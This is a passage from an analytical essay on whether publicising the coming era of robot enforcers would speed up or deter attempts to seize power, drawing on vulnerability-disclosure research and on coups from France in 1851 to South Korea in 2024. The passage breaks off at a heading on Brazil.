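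The companies did publish the remedy. They urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics, and said they would move their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. A bank can follow this advice without knowing how anyone would break its old encryption, so leaving out the method does defenders little harm.

Anthropic had disclosed more when the risk was lower. In July 2026, it described two other attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital-signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

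The December announcement left outsiders unsure how worried to be. Three days earlier, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, had said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. It also points out that only two companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's cryptography fails. If one of those officials had bad intentions, few people could notice.

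The statement could also lead hostile intelligence services to copy encrypted data sooner, because they now know that the weaknesses exist and that some valuable targets will be out of reach by mid-2027. The companies accepted this risk partly because, they said, American labs are not the only ones doing such research. It is too early to know whether the statement has made anyone act sooner.

### Where the comparison with software fails

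Software makers can often write a patch in days or weeks, but a constitutional safeguard can take years. The earlier end to attacks that Mitra and Ransbotham found depended on defenders being able to act quickly. If publicity about robots brought attempts to seize power forward by two years and safeguards forward by only one, the attempts could come before the safeguards were in place.

In June 2010, somebody published a flaw in Windows before Microsoft had a patch. Microsoft responded with temporary workarounds, then published blog posts that reported the growing number of attacks and urged people to use the workarounds. A legislature could also act before constitutional protections are in place, by refusing to pay for armed robots until the government explains who will command them. Campaigners who ask for quick measures like this first and permanent law later would leave a would-be autocrat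 less time to exploit.

A steady total number of attacks is also less reassuring for coups than for software. A firm can recover from an intrusion, but a country may not recover from one successful seizure of power by a ruler who controls the robots. Mitra and Ransbotham's most relevant result for coups is therefore that the risk of a first attack rose under full disclosure.

The software studies probably understate how much publicity would deter would-be autocrats. Most hackers are anonymous, work from a distance and lose little when an attempt fails, but a president who tries to close parliament acts in public and may go to prison. If officers and judges were more alert, such a president could be deterred from trying at all, whereas an alert security team mostly sends hackers to look for an easier target.

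An attacker can learn of a flaw by studying its patch, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. A law applies to the whole country on the day it takes effect, but a president can learn of the weakness it fixes by reading the bill months beforehand, which makes a distant start date more dangerous.

### Briefing officials who may be aspirants

Coordinated disclosure works because the software's maker, who is told about the flaw privately, usually wants to fix it. The equivalent for robots, privately briefing the government so that it has time to adopt safeguards, is riskier because the head of government, the defence minister and the army chief are among the people most able to misuse the robots. If one of them is a would-be autocrat, the briefing informs that person but not the people who would defend against a takeover.

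In their LSE article, Ransbotham and Mitra give four reasons why people who find a software flaw can't tell only the good people about it. The line between good and bad people is blurred, secrets leak, repairs take time to spread, and some attackers already know about the flaw. All four apply here, and the first is a bigger problem than in software because people's intentions can change. A defence minister who sincerely wants safeguards this year may no longer want them after losing an election.

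If a campaigner briefs 20 senior officials, and each independently has a 3% chance of being a would-be autocrat or of telling one, there is about a 46% chance that the briefing reaches a would-be autocrat. That risk would be tolerable if the briefing covered only the general idea, which a would-be autocrat could easily pick up elsewhere, but much more serious if it explained how to change whose orders the robots obey.

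Adding a 90-day deadline could make matters worse, because a would-be autocrat would then know exactly how long they have before everyone else receives the warning. A software maker, by contrast, has a reason to write the patch before the finder's deadline.

### Four ways to publish about the window

Full publication would release everything, including forecasts of when robots could replace human enforcers, which safeguards are missing and how to evade safeguards. It would reach people whom private briefings would leave out, such as junior officers, voters and staff at robot companies, and let outside experts correct exaggerated claims. As with a televised hearing, officers would also know that their colleagues had received the same warning. But the software studies suggest that full publication would lead would-be autocrats to act sooner, and it would also give them the evasion methods.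 It is easiest to defend when they already have the information or when somebody can fix the weaknesses within weeks.

Campaigners could also publish the remedies without a timetable. They would explain that rulers still depend on human enforcers and propose specific rules for commanding armed robots, but would not estimate when that dependence will end. Anthropic and OpenAI did something fairly similar in December 2026, except that they gave dates for their own repairs. This approach gives legislators something to do and a would-be autocrat less help with planning.

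Proposing rules without giving a date has drawbacks. Legislators who hear no date may decide that the matter can wait. A proposed rule still reveals the gap it would fill, and once parliament schedules a vote, would-be autocrats have a date anyway. This still looks like the best starting point for most public writing about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police, particularly if the first remedies can take effect quickly. If legislators keep postponing the issue, a rough range of dates may be worth adding.

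A private briefing could go to rival institutions at the same time, for example to opposition members of a defence committee, the national auditor, a senior judge and the general staff. Each would know that the others had received it, so a would-be autocrat in one institution couldn't suppress the warning unnoticed. Research on software flaws provides some support for limited sharing. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey studied markets that reward people for reporting flaws privately. Using two years of alerts, they found that disclosure through these markets slowed the spread of attacks and reduced their number.

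But small groups may leak valuable information. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, by Kannan and Telang (2005), models a company that buys information about flaws and shares it only with paying clients. In the model, this nearly always serves the public worse than an organisation that warns everyone, because the company has an incentive to leak. A politician briefed confidentially about robots might also leak selectively, to damage a rival or justify a purge. A dictatorship may have no independent institution to brief. Private briefing therefore makes most sense for evasion methods, and only where the institutions are real rivals.

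Silence avoids teaching anyone and sets no deadline. The Microsoft flaw shows that keeping quiet can work for a while, but Microsoft was using that time to write a patch. Parliaments and electorates can't prepare a law about robots without discussing it. Attackers may also already be using a flaw while it is kept quiet. A study by the security company Symantec, which Stewart and Cross cite, found that attackers had used a set of flaws for an average of 312 days before the public learned of them. Silence about the window would make sense only if would-be autocrats were unlikely to think of it themselves and somebody was already building the safeguards in private. Neither condition seems to hold for the general idea, though both might hold for a few months after someone discovers a new way to take control of a robot fleet, while the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

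## Coups and consolidations that came before a known deadline

Real seizures of power are a better guide than hacking to how would-be autocrats respond to a deadline, because a president who closes parliament risks far more than a hacker does. In France in 1851, the Philippines in 1972, the Soviet Union in 1991, Pakistan in 1999 and Turkey in 2016, a ruler or a group of officials or officers believed they would soon lose their chance and acted. In each country, people had also publicly warned that a coup might be coming. Diaries, memoirs and court cases give some idea of when the planning began, which helps show whether the warnings could have caused the attempt or only changed its date.

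### Louis-Napoleon's term limit

Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte won the presidency of France in December 1848. The constitution gave him a four-year term and barred him from standing again immediately, so politicians knew from the start that he had to leave office in May 1852.

Louis Napoleon could lawfully stay in office only if the National Assembly amended the constitution. Karl Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Napoleon* (1852), describes how the deputies had to decide whether to do so in May 1851, when the last year of their own term began. In July, 446 deputies voted for revision and 278 against, short of the three-quarters majority the constitution required.

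By then the president had removed the general most able to stop him. Nicolas Changarnier commanded the regular troops in Paris and the city's National Guard, and he sided with the Assembly. Louis-Napoleon dismissed him in January 1851. The deputies brought down the ministers in protest, but no soldiers rose in Changarnier's defence.

According to Ortzen's *Operation Rubicon, December 1851*, the president agreed to a coup that summer, when his half-brother, Auguste de Morny, raised the idea again during a walk in the gardens of the Elysée palace. The conspirators first considered September, when the Assembly would be in recess. General Saint-Arnaud, whom they needed to lead the troops, objected that deputies scattered around the country could organise resistance there. So the conspirators postponed the coup, and in October the president made Saint-Arnaud minister of war.

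In November the questors, the deputies responsible for the Assembly's building and security, proposed a law confirming that the Assembly could call out troops directly. The law would have given soldiers in Paris a lawful alternative to the president's orders, and Saint-Arnaud was prepared to act at once if it passed. But the bill failed on 17 November by 408 votes to 300, largely because many republicans feared the Assembly's royalists more than they feared the president. The coup took place on 2 December, the anniversary of Napoleon I's coronation.

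According to an admiring account written after the coup, the president decided to act only when the questors brought their bill. Morny's recollection of the summer makes this unlikely, and the president, having overthrown the assembly, had an obvious reason to claim that it had attacked him first. The bill might have brought the coup forward by two weeks if it had passed, but it was not the source of the plan.

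Public warnings had circulated for almost three years. Louis-Napoleon had sounded out Changarnier about a coup as early as January 1849, and the former prime minister Adolphe Thiers spoke openly of the danger in the winter of 1850–51. A newspaper later printed a conversation in which one of the president's allies tried to win Changarnier over. None of this seems to have hurried the president, and after a while it no longer alarmed his opponents. Victor Hugo, then a deputy, wrote in *History of a Crime* (available from Project Gutenberg) that by 1 December it had become "humiliating" to believe in a coup. That day his colleague Colonel Charras unloaded his pistols, and the police arrested Charras the next morning.

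Louis-Napoleon had encouraged this mood. According to Hugo, four days before the coup Louis-Napoleon assured a republican deputy that five colonels of the Paris garrison had told him the army would never attack the Assembly.

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte spent most of 1851 choosing commanders, then staged a coup five months before he had to leave office. It succeeded, and he ruled France until 1870.

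### Marcos and the exposed plan

The Philippine case is the closest of the five to a test of publicity, because President Ferdinand Marcos imposed martial law ten days after an opposition senator publicly described a secret plan. Marcos's second term was due to end in December 1973, and the constitution did not allow him a third.

Marcos had spent years preparing to declare martial law. In December 1969, according to *How Marcos Kept his Martial Law Plans a Secret* (Ariate and Reyes, 2021), he asked Juan Ponce Enrile, later his defence minister, to study his emergency powers. Enrile then spent about six months drafting what became the proclamation. Marcos gave other aides separate tasks, such as a study of Asian dictatorships and a plan for government without Congress, and kept to himself how they fitted together.

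Marcos also checked privately whether the United States would oppose him. In January 1971 President Nixon told his ambassador that he would back Marcos "to the hilt", as long as Marcos was protecting the political system and not setting himself up as a military dictator. Marcos asked the ambassador again in May 1972. He learned more about his chances from these conversations than he could have from the newspapers.

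By May 1972 the armed forces were updating their list of people to arrest. On 1 August, Marcos and a few commanders discussed possible dates for declaring martial law within the next two months, according to the Martial Law Chronicles Project's *The anniversary of the declaration of martial law is on September 23*. Marcos thought seven was his lucky number, so every date they considered ended in seven or was divisible by seven.

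Marcos's deadline was less firm than Louis-Napoleon's. A convention was rewriting the constitution, and in July it voted for a parliamentary system. Marcos noted in a diary entry reprinted in the Inquirer's *Marcos diaries* (2013) that this opened the way for him to become prime minister. His entry on the Philippine Diary Project website records that on 6 September the convention rejected, by 155 votes to 131, a resolution that would have barred him from the post. He could still lose a popular vote on the new constitution, or the election after it. According to an American assessment quoted in CANVAS's *US NSA takes note of Martial Law*, he probably acted partly because he wasn't sure of staying in power legally after 1973.

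On 13 September, Senator Benigno Aquino told the Senate about a military plan called Oplan Sagittarius. According to the text in The Philippine Star's *Martial Law*, he said confidential sources in the armed forces had described a plan to put Greater Manila under the Philippine Constabulary, a military police force, perhaps as a prelude to martial law. That same day, Marcos wrote in his diary that he and his advisers had set 21 September as the deadline.

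Marcos's diary is direct evidence that hostile publicity was a reason to hurry. On 18 September, he wrote that his commanders all agreed "the earlier we do it the better" because of a propaganda campaign in the media. Rappler's *Martial law never again* gives a fuller text of the entry, which adds that they feared the campaign would weaken their support among the people.

Other evidence suggests that the effect was small. The last day that fitted the conditions discussed on 1 August was 28 September. If Marcos meant to keep to them, Aquino's speech could have brought martial law forward by a week at most, and 21 September was a suitable date anyway. The diary is also unreliable. The Inquirer's *Prelude to martial law* (2012) warns that diaries are self-serving, and Marcos may have wanted future readers to think that the press had forced him to act.

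Private intelligence doesn't explain the timing either. Aquino met Enrile in confidence late on 7 September, and Enrile reported the conversation to Marcos. But Marcos had written in his diary at 9:10 p.m., before the meeting, that he had spent the afternoon finishing the papers for martial law (text at the Philippine Diary Project).

Congress's timetable probably affected the final date more than Aquino did. Enrile later said Marcos wanted legislators to go home first so they couldn't resist, and expected them to adjourn on 22 September. They extended their session by a day instead. Soldiers began the arrests around midnight on the 22nd, and Marcos announced martial law on television the following evening.

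Aquino's speech gave the country nine days' notice of martial law, but it did little good. Marcos said that Sagittarius was an ordinary contingency plan, and a document later found in his palace suggests that this may have been literally true. He then accused Aquino's Liberal Party of plotting with communists, selectively using what Aquino had told Enrile. Marcos's diary for 19 September describes collecting statements against Aquino from captured guerrillas (Philippine Diary Project). Ariate and Reyes think this counter-attack somewhat weakened the effect of Aquino's disclosure.

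Marcos made the decision before he had a formal justification for it. He set the date with his commanders on 18 September, and two days later the general staff recommended emergency powers, including martial law (Philippine Diary Project).

The American ambassador, Henry Byroade, had even better information than the Senate. He asked Marcos about martial law on 14 September and reported Marcos's denial to Washington in a cable described in the Inquirer's *History unfolding in September 1972 US cable* (2017). On the evening of 20 September, someone close to Marcos gave Byroade a copy of the proclamation. Byroade went to see Marcos, then told Washington he was unsure whether he had even delayed martial law. According to SubSelfie's *September 21, 1972* (2020), the CIA had heard that the date was 19 September.

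Aquino was ambivalent. The day before his speech, he told an American diplomat that Marcos would declare martial law and that he would support Marcos "for the good of the country", according to the Inquirer's *What Ninoy told the US about Marcos* (2017). Newspaper and television station owners apparently couldn't imagine soldiers shutting them down. About 30,000 people attended a protest rally in Manila on 21 September, but nobody had arranged what judges, legislators or officers would do if the warning came true.

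By then Marcos knew that the plan had leaked. In an entry quoted in the Inquirer's *US ambassador on martial law* (2022), he complained of "a pipeline to Ninoy Aquino", who seemed to know that the proclamation would come that weekend. He called this dangerous but went ahead. Aquino was among the first people arrested, and Marcos stayed in power until 1986.

### The Union Treaty

On 2 August 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced on television that the first of the country's republics would sign a new Union Treaty on 20 August. The treaty would have transferred much of the central government's power to the republics. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* explains why this alarmed the hardliners around him. The republics would have gained control over taxes, natural resources and even parts of the security apparatus. A new cabinet would have followed, and the KGB chairman,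 Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence and interior ministers, Dmitry Yazov and Boris Pugo, would almost certainly have lost their jobs.

Kryuchkov probably learned from a private source that the men's jobs were at risk. On the night of 29 July, Gorbachev had talked with Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, about replacing several of them. Yeltsin later wrote that the KGB had recorded the conversation. The plotters therefore probably learned of their likely dismissal secretly, and of the signing date publicly, within about four days of each other, and it is impossible to say which mattered more.

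The plotters had been thinking about a coup for much longer. The KGB began to consider one in September 1990, according to the encyclopedia article *1991 Soviet coup d'état attempt*, and British intelligence believed that parts of the army and the KGB rehearsed one in February 1991. In June 1991 the prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, asked parliament for some of Gorbachev's powers but did not get them.

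Warnings were frequent as well. In December 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, resigned in front of parliament and said that a dictatorship was coming. In June 1991 the mayor of Moscow, Gavriil Popov, privately warned the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, as Matlock recalled in Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011). Matlock explained in a letter on the Gorbachev Foundation's website (2011) that Popov meant the message for Yeltsin, who was visiting Washington. President George H. W. Bush also telephoned Gorbachev and, according to Matlock, named Popov as the source on a line the KGB could monitor. Kryuchkov may therefore have learned that the plot had leaked, but the plotters didn't strike for another two months.

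The plotters acted once the treaty had a signing date. On 18 August a delegation went to Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea and demanded his cooperation, but he refused. The next morning, a day before the signing, state television announced that an emergency committee had taken power. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup* states that the plotters chose the time to prevent the signing. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a known deadline prompting people to act before it.

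The treaty was also partly a defence against the plotters. Kachurovskaya and Fishman (2016) report in *Russia's Brightest Moment* that Gorbachev had long known hardliners were manoeuvring against him, and hoped to protect himself by making allies of the republics' leaders. But the treaty's start date was public, and until then the men it would have removed still commanded the army, the police and the KGB, while Gorbachev spent the last two weeks on holiday.

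Rumours of a coup seem to have made Gorbachev less careful. Time called the attempt possibly "the most widely advertised coup in history" and suggested that the volume of rumours had dulled his instincts. One adviser said that he gave Gorbachev the names of likely plotters and that Gorbachev replied that they lacked the courage. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), Gorbachev ignored the American warning because he thought only a "madman" would attempt a coup.

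Haste probably hurt the plotters. They made their detailed preparations in about two weeks and failed to arrest Yeltsin, who reached the Russian parliament and led the resistance from there. Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, describes a British embassy telegram that mentioned their indecision, and notes that key army units eventually disobeyed orders. The coup collapsed on 21 August. More time might not have saved it, since the plotters had already had eleven months to think and could not be sure of their soldiers at any time. The Soviet Union, which they had wanted to preserve, dissolved in December. John Dunlop's *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* attributes this directly to changes that the failed coup set in motion.

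### Officers about to lose their posts

In Pakistan and Turkey, the people who acted against the government were soldiers, and the deadline they faced was their own removal. Generals who expect a president to replace them with robots would be in a similar position.

On 12 October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, prompted a coup by dismissing the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was flying home from Sri Lanka. State television announced the dismissal that afternoon, and within hours senior officers who saw the news sent troops to the television station and Sharif's house. The government tried to stop Musharraf's plane from landing.

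Musharraf always presented the coup as a response to the dismissal. But Shahid Aziz, a general who took part, later wrote that Musharraf and several colleagues had agreed before the trip to overthrow Sharif if he tried to remove Musharraf. If so, the dismissal determined only the timing of a coup they had already planned. The officers had reason to expect a dismissal because Sharif had forced out the previous army chief, Jehangir Karamat, a year earlier.

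In September 1999 an American official also warned publicly that the United States would strongly oppose any unconstitutional change of government in Pakistan. The warning didn't deter the army, and nothing suggests that it made the army act sooner.

Speed helped in this case. The army's chain of command still worked, and most senior officers were on the same side. The same trigger led to a much worse result in Guinea-Bissau in 1998, when President João Bernardo Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané. Mané and his supporters rebelled promptly but didn't control the whole army, and they removed Vieira only after eleven months of civil war.

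The Turkish coup attempt began on 15 July 2016. Turkey's Supreme Military Council was due to meet in early August for its annual decisions on promotions and retirements. Many officers expected the council to remove people suspected of following Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States and a former ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blames Gülen's followers for the coup attempt, but Gülen denied any part in it. Rumours of a coup had been common enough that the general staff publicly denied them at the end of March.

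According to Turkish prosecutors, the plotters held planning meetings in Ankara in early July and meant to strike at 3 a.m. on 16 July. On the afternoon of 15 July, an army pilot told the intelligence service that he had orders to help seize its chief. The general staff began restricting flights, and the plotters started the coup about six hours early.

A private leak made the plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt act early, which was disastrous for them. They moved at nine or ten in the evening, when the streets were full, television audiences were large and Erdoğan could call people out to resist. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters, and the coup had failed by morning. Within two weeks the government had dismissed 149 generals and admirals, around two in five, probably a far larger purge than the August meeting would have produced.

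It is hard to tell how much the six hours mattered. Most of the army had not joined the plot, which might have failed even if it had begun at 3 a.m. But the pilot's report almost certainly did more to defeat the plot than months of public rumour, because it reached people who could ground aircraft that afternoon.

### Deadlines that nobody tried to beat

Historians study these five episodes because someone tried to seize or consolidate power. A reader who looks only at coups will find that many of the plotters faced a deadline, because nearly every politician and general faces one.

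Examples of presidents who attempted self-coups before a term limit don't show that term limits raise the risk unless we also know how often other presidents attempt them. Suppose 200 presidents reach a term limit and ten of them attempt a self-coup in their final year, a rate of 5%. If presidents with no deadline in sight attempt ten self-coups in 1,000 years in office, their rate is 1% a year, and term limits look dangerous. If they attempt fifty, their rate is also 5%, and term limits seem to make no difference.

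Many deadlines have passed without a coup or a successful attempt to stay in power. In May 2006, Nigeria's Senate rejected an amendment that would have allowed President Olusegun Obasanjo a third term, and he left office a year later. In 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum on a third term for President Álvaro Uribe, who left office later that year. In Senegal, President Macky Sall went further and postponed the February 2024 election, but the Constitutional Council annulled the postponement and he stepped down in April.

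Like Marcos, Fidel Ramos faced a term limit as president of the Philippines, where a new constitution allowed him only one term. He had commanded the constabulary in 1972 and attended the meetings at which Marcos planned martial law. When his supporters campaigned in 1997 to change the constitution, a huge crowd gathered in Manila to oppose them on 21 September, the anniversary of Marcos's proclamation. Ramos left office on time in 1998. Nobody knows whether he would have tried to stay if people had been less watchful.

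Dismissals don't always provoke officers either. Karamat left without resisting in 1998, although the same prime minister's next attempt at a dismissal brought down his government. Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, retired the country's two most senior generals in August 2012 without a revolt, but the man he promoted in their place overthrew him a year later. Sudduth notes that Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty and had them executed in front of their colleagues, and that Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. Neither ruler lost power as a result.

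These examples are also hand-picked, so they can't supply the missing rates. Datasets on coups are more systematic, but they have the same gap because they list only attempts. They omit cases such as a president who considered closing parliament but decided against it after reading the newspapers.

That gap also limits the use of Chin and Wright's success rates for coups and self-coups. Readers can't tell from them how a leader would fare after hurrying to beat a deadline, and the rates don't separate attempts that followed a public exposure from those that surprised everyone.

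A better study would start with the deadlines, for example by listing every president who has reached a term limit since 1950. It would record whether the press had warned of a self-coup and whether courts or legislators had prepared for one, then count the attempts. The result would still be inconclusive, because journalists write more warnings about presidents who already look dangerous, which would make warnings seem to cause coups even if they had no effect.

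### Warnings and dates

Comparing the five cases with each other avoids part of this problem. Each country had many public warnings and only one attempt, so we can examine whether the attempt followed the warnings or something else.

| Case | Planning had begun by | What seems to have set the date | Change that warnings of a coup could have made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1851 | Summer 1851 | Securing the army before the president's term ended | None visible | Succeeded |
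| Philippines, 1972 | December 1969 | Marcos's list of dates and Congress's timetable | About a week earlier | Succeeded |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | September 1990 | The treaty signing | None visible | Failed in three days |
| Pakistan, 1999 | Probably before the army chief's trip | His dismissal | None visible | Succeeded |
| Turkey, 2016 | Early July 2016 | The August council meeting, then an informer | None visible | Failed overnight |

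None of these would-be autocrats seems to have got the idea from a public warning. This is weak evidence about robots, because they all already knew what soldiers could do for them.

The cases also suggest that public warnings of a coup are less provocative than setting a start date for a safeguard. Louis-Napoleon, Marcos and Kryuchkov all tolerated such warnings for months or years. But Kryuchkov and his allies responded to a set date within seventeen days, and Saint-Arnaud was ready to respond to the questors' bill immediately. These are only two examples, and neither shows how often rulers accept a new safeguard without resisting. They do fit the models of timing, in which expected rules matter more than general suspicion.

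Warnings alone also did little to help defenders. The French deputies, the Philippine Senate and Gorbachev had all heard that a coup was possible, and repetition seems to have made at least two of them less alert. Turkey's general staff did better with a report about one specific afternoon, because it could respond by grounding aircraft. Warnings about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police could fail in the same way if people hear them for ten years before any country has enough robots to matter. Campaigners might do better to tie each warning to a visible event, such as a change in who commands a robot unit, and to name an official who must respond.

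Haste helped Musharraf's colleagues, who already controlled the army, but hurt the plotters in Moscow and Ankara, who didn't. Louis-Napoleon and Marcos hardly hurried. They held the highest office, had time to choose their commanders and faced deadlines many months away. A ruler without enough reliable soldiers and police would therefore take a large risk by striking early, at least until robots can do their work.

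Gorbachev's case is the most worrying for people designing safeguards, because his reform would have removed the security chiefs on a published date and left them in command until then. A law on armed robots could repeat this mistake if it announced in autumn that the defence minister would lose control of the robots in January, but left the minister in charge of them until then. Gorbachev might have been safer if he had replaced Kryuchkov and Yazov before announcing the signing, although dismissing an army chief can also start a coup, as it did under Sharif.

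## Cases and experiments in which defenders were warned

The French deputies and Gorbachev heard many warnings and did little in response. Public warnings also came before three more recent crises, in the United States in January 2021, Brazil in 2022 and South Korea in 2024, and each time the president failed to get what he wanted. That alone doesn't show the warnings worked, because attempts to seize or keep power fail for many reasons. It matters more whether the warnings led legislators and officers to do things they wouldn't have done otherwise.

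### South Korea's unpopular warning

In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a senior lawmaker in South Korea's opposition Democratic Party, warned that President Yoon Suk Yeol might be plotting to declare martial law. Even Yoon's fiercest critics were sceptical, according to the Quincy Institute's *South Koreans Know What Dictatorship Looks Like*. The country had not been under martial law since it became a democracy in the late 1980s, and the warning sounded like party politics.

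The party based its case mainly on Yoon's nomination of Kim Yong-hyun, a retired general and close ally who ran the presidential security service, as defence minister. It said the nomination was meant to remove anyone in the cabinet who might object to martial law. It claimed to have sources but didn't name them. The documents it pointed to dated from 2017, under a different president, and an earlier investigation had found no illegal plot behind them. Daum News' *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024) called the claims unsupported. Kim Yong-hyun told his confirmation hearing that he had no intention of proposing martial law, and Yoon's spokesperson called the warnings a ploy to start an impeachment.

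The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, was more specific when he met the ruling party's leader, Han Dong-hoon. He described a plot to detain opposition lawmakers so that they couldn't vote to revoke martial law. The Daum News column *Wild, wild rumors on declaring martial law* called the idea ridiculous. Han demanded evidence, and an editorial in The Korea Times (2024) treated the lack of it as a serious problem. Another senior member of the ruling party said that "the rumormonger should keep his mouth shut" (The Korea Times, 2024).

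This scepticism was fairly reasonable given what the party had made public. The party turned out to be right about Kim Yong-hyun and the plan to arrest lawmakers, but seven-year-old documents were poor evidence for either.

In October, Kim Min-seok added that the government was preparing "to create a war situation and link it to martial law". He was reacting to leaked text messages in which a ruling-party lawmaker urged Yoon's national security adviser to attack the North Korean military, according to the Asia Business Daily article *Kim Min-seok*. The ruling party called the messages private. Courts later found that the government was flying drones over Pyongyang that month to provoke North Korea.

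### When Yoon began planning

South Korean courts disagree about when Yoon started to prepare. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors had argued that he spent about a year preparing for a long dictatorship, but the court found too little evidence of this. It concluded that on 1 December 2024, two days before declaring martial law, he decided to use force against the National Assembly. According to the summary of the judgment in The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*, Yoon's earlier remarks to Kim Yong-hyun over meals could have been just grumbling, and the operation was too crude to have taken long to plan.

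Another panel of the same court traced the events leading to martial law further back. In June 2026 it sentenced Yoon to 30 years for the drone flights, saying he had ordered them to create the conditions for martial law. It found that he had talked about emergency powers in 2023 and had needed to create a pretext from September 2024, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reported that an appeals court cut the sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026 but agreed about the purpose of the flights.

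In a third ruling, in the trial of former justice minister Park Sung-jae, the judges dated the preparations to 2023. According to 서울신문's *'노상원 수첩' 인정한 법원* (2026), they accepted as evidence a notebook kept by Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence. The drone court had excluded the notebook, and the insurrection court had given it little weight because nobody could tell when Noh wrote it.

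The disagreement may narrow on 26 January 2027, when the appeal judges in the insurrection case are due to rule (홍 2026, *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*). Jang (2026), in *Private Use of Military Power, Betrayal of the People*, expects the drone ruling to affect how they date Yoon's decision. Yoon denies planning a self-coup, and said in his closing statement that he had never even thought about a long dictatorship (최 2026, *윤석열, 2심 최후진술서 "친위쿠데타 아냐"*).

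None of these accounts suggests that the warnings had much influence on when Yoon acted. If he decided on 1 December, he did so more than three months after the first warning. The February judgment attributes his decision to the opposition's budget cuts and its impeachment of officials, and its summary doesn't mention the warnings. If he was already discussing emergency powers in 2023, the opposition can't have given him the idea in August 2024.

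The findings about September 2024 leave more room for doubt, because the search for a pretext began in the same month that the warnings became loud. Yoon might have concluded that he would soon lose his chance, but a simpler explanation is that Kim Yong-hyun became defence minister that month. The February court found that Kim had encouraged Yoon and planned the deployment of troops. If the opposition provoked Yoon, it probably did so by impeaching his officials, which took away some of his power, rather than by predicting what he would do.

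The warnings also failed to deter him. They may have made his plan worse, though the evidence is indirect. The February court found that Kim Yong-hyun only hinted at the plan to his commanders, partly to keep it secret and partly because they might resist. The national and Seoul police chiefs did not learn until the day itself that soldiers would go to the Assembly, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-hyun, Noh Sang-won and Others Sentenced to Prison* (2026). Plotters always have reasons for secrecy, and no court has said that the public warnings added to them. But a minister who has just denied under questioning that he would propose martial law can hardly start rehearsing it with a large staff.

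### The night of 3 December

Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:23 p.m. Within two and a half hours the National Assembly had voted to demand its end, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it, so the opposition needed to get 151 members into the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

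CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* reports that the Democratic Party, which had been raising the alarm since September, quickly called its members to the Assembly. Lee broadcast live on the way there and asked citizens to come too, saying the army would probably try to arrest lawmakers, the same danger he had raised with Han three months earlier. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* treats the broadcast as an important part of the response. Lee and his colleagues had already thought about a plot to prevent the vote, so they presumably needed less time to see that the vote was what mattered.

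Other evidence suggests that the warnings made only a small difference. Wi Sung-lac, a prominent Democratic Party lawmaker, watched the announcement in shock but knew at once that he had to avoid arrest and join his colleagues. To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* links this to his childhood under military rule. Many lawmakers who remembered the dictatorship could have gone to the Assembly without any warning. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* says that almost nobody in the country expected martial law. Even Kim Min-seok missed the vote. According to Financial News (2026), he found the entrances to the chamber locked and arrived seconds too late.

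All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law. They included 18 from Yoon's own party, who had gone in with Han, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote*. The other 172 votes would have been enough to pass the motion, but it would have failed if soldiers or police had kept out 40 more members. A warning could therefore have mattered even if it only made a few dozen lawmakers leave home ten minutes sooner, though nobody has measured whether it did.

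In September 2024 some of the party's lawmakers proposed requiring the Assembly's consent for martial law in peacetime, but the bill had not passed when martial law was declared in December. The Assembly changed the rules only in July 2025, when it barred soldiers and police from entering without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025). The rule that helped on the night of the declaration was already in the constitution, and lawmakers knew how to use it.

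Soldiers and citizens gave the lawmakers time. The Asia Business Daily's *'We Were Different'... The Night of Martial Law* describes about 4,000 people gathering near the Assembly and blocking troops. The Australian Institute credits the passive response of soldiers and police with a critical role in the failure of martial law. That passivity is hard to trace to the warnings. The February court found that the commanders thought they had to obey, and that they feared what Kim Yong-hyun had hinted at and hoped it would never happen. This suggests they had not spent the autumn deciding which orders to refuse. Vague instructions and Yoon's order not to carry live ammunition probably did more than the warnings to slow the troops.

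### Brazil's generals

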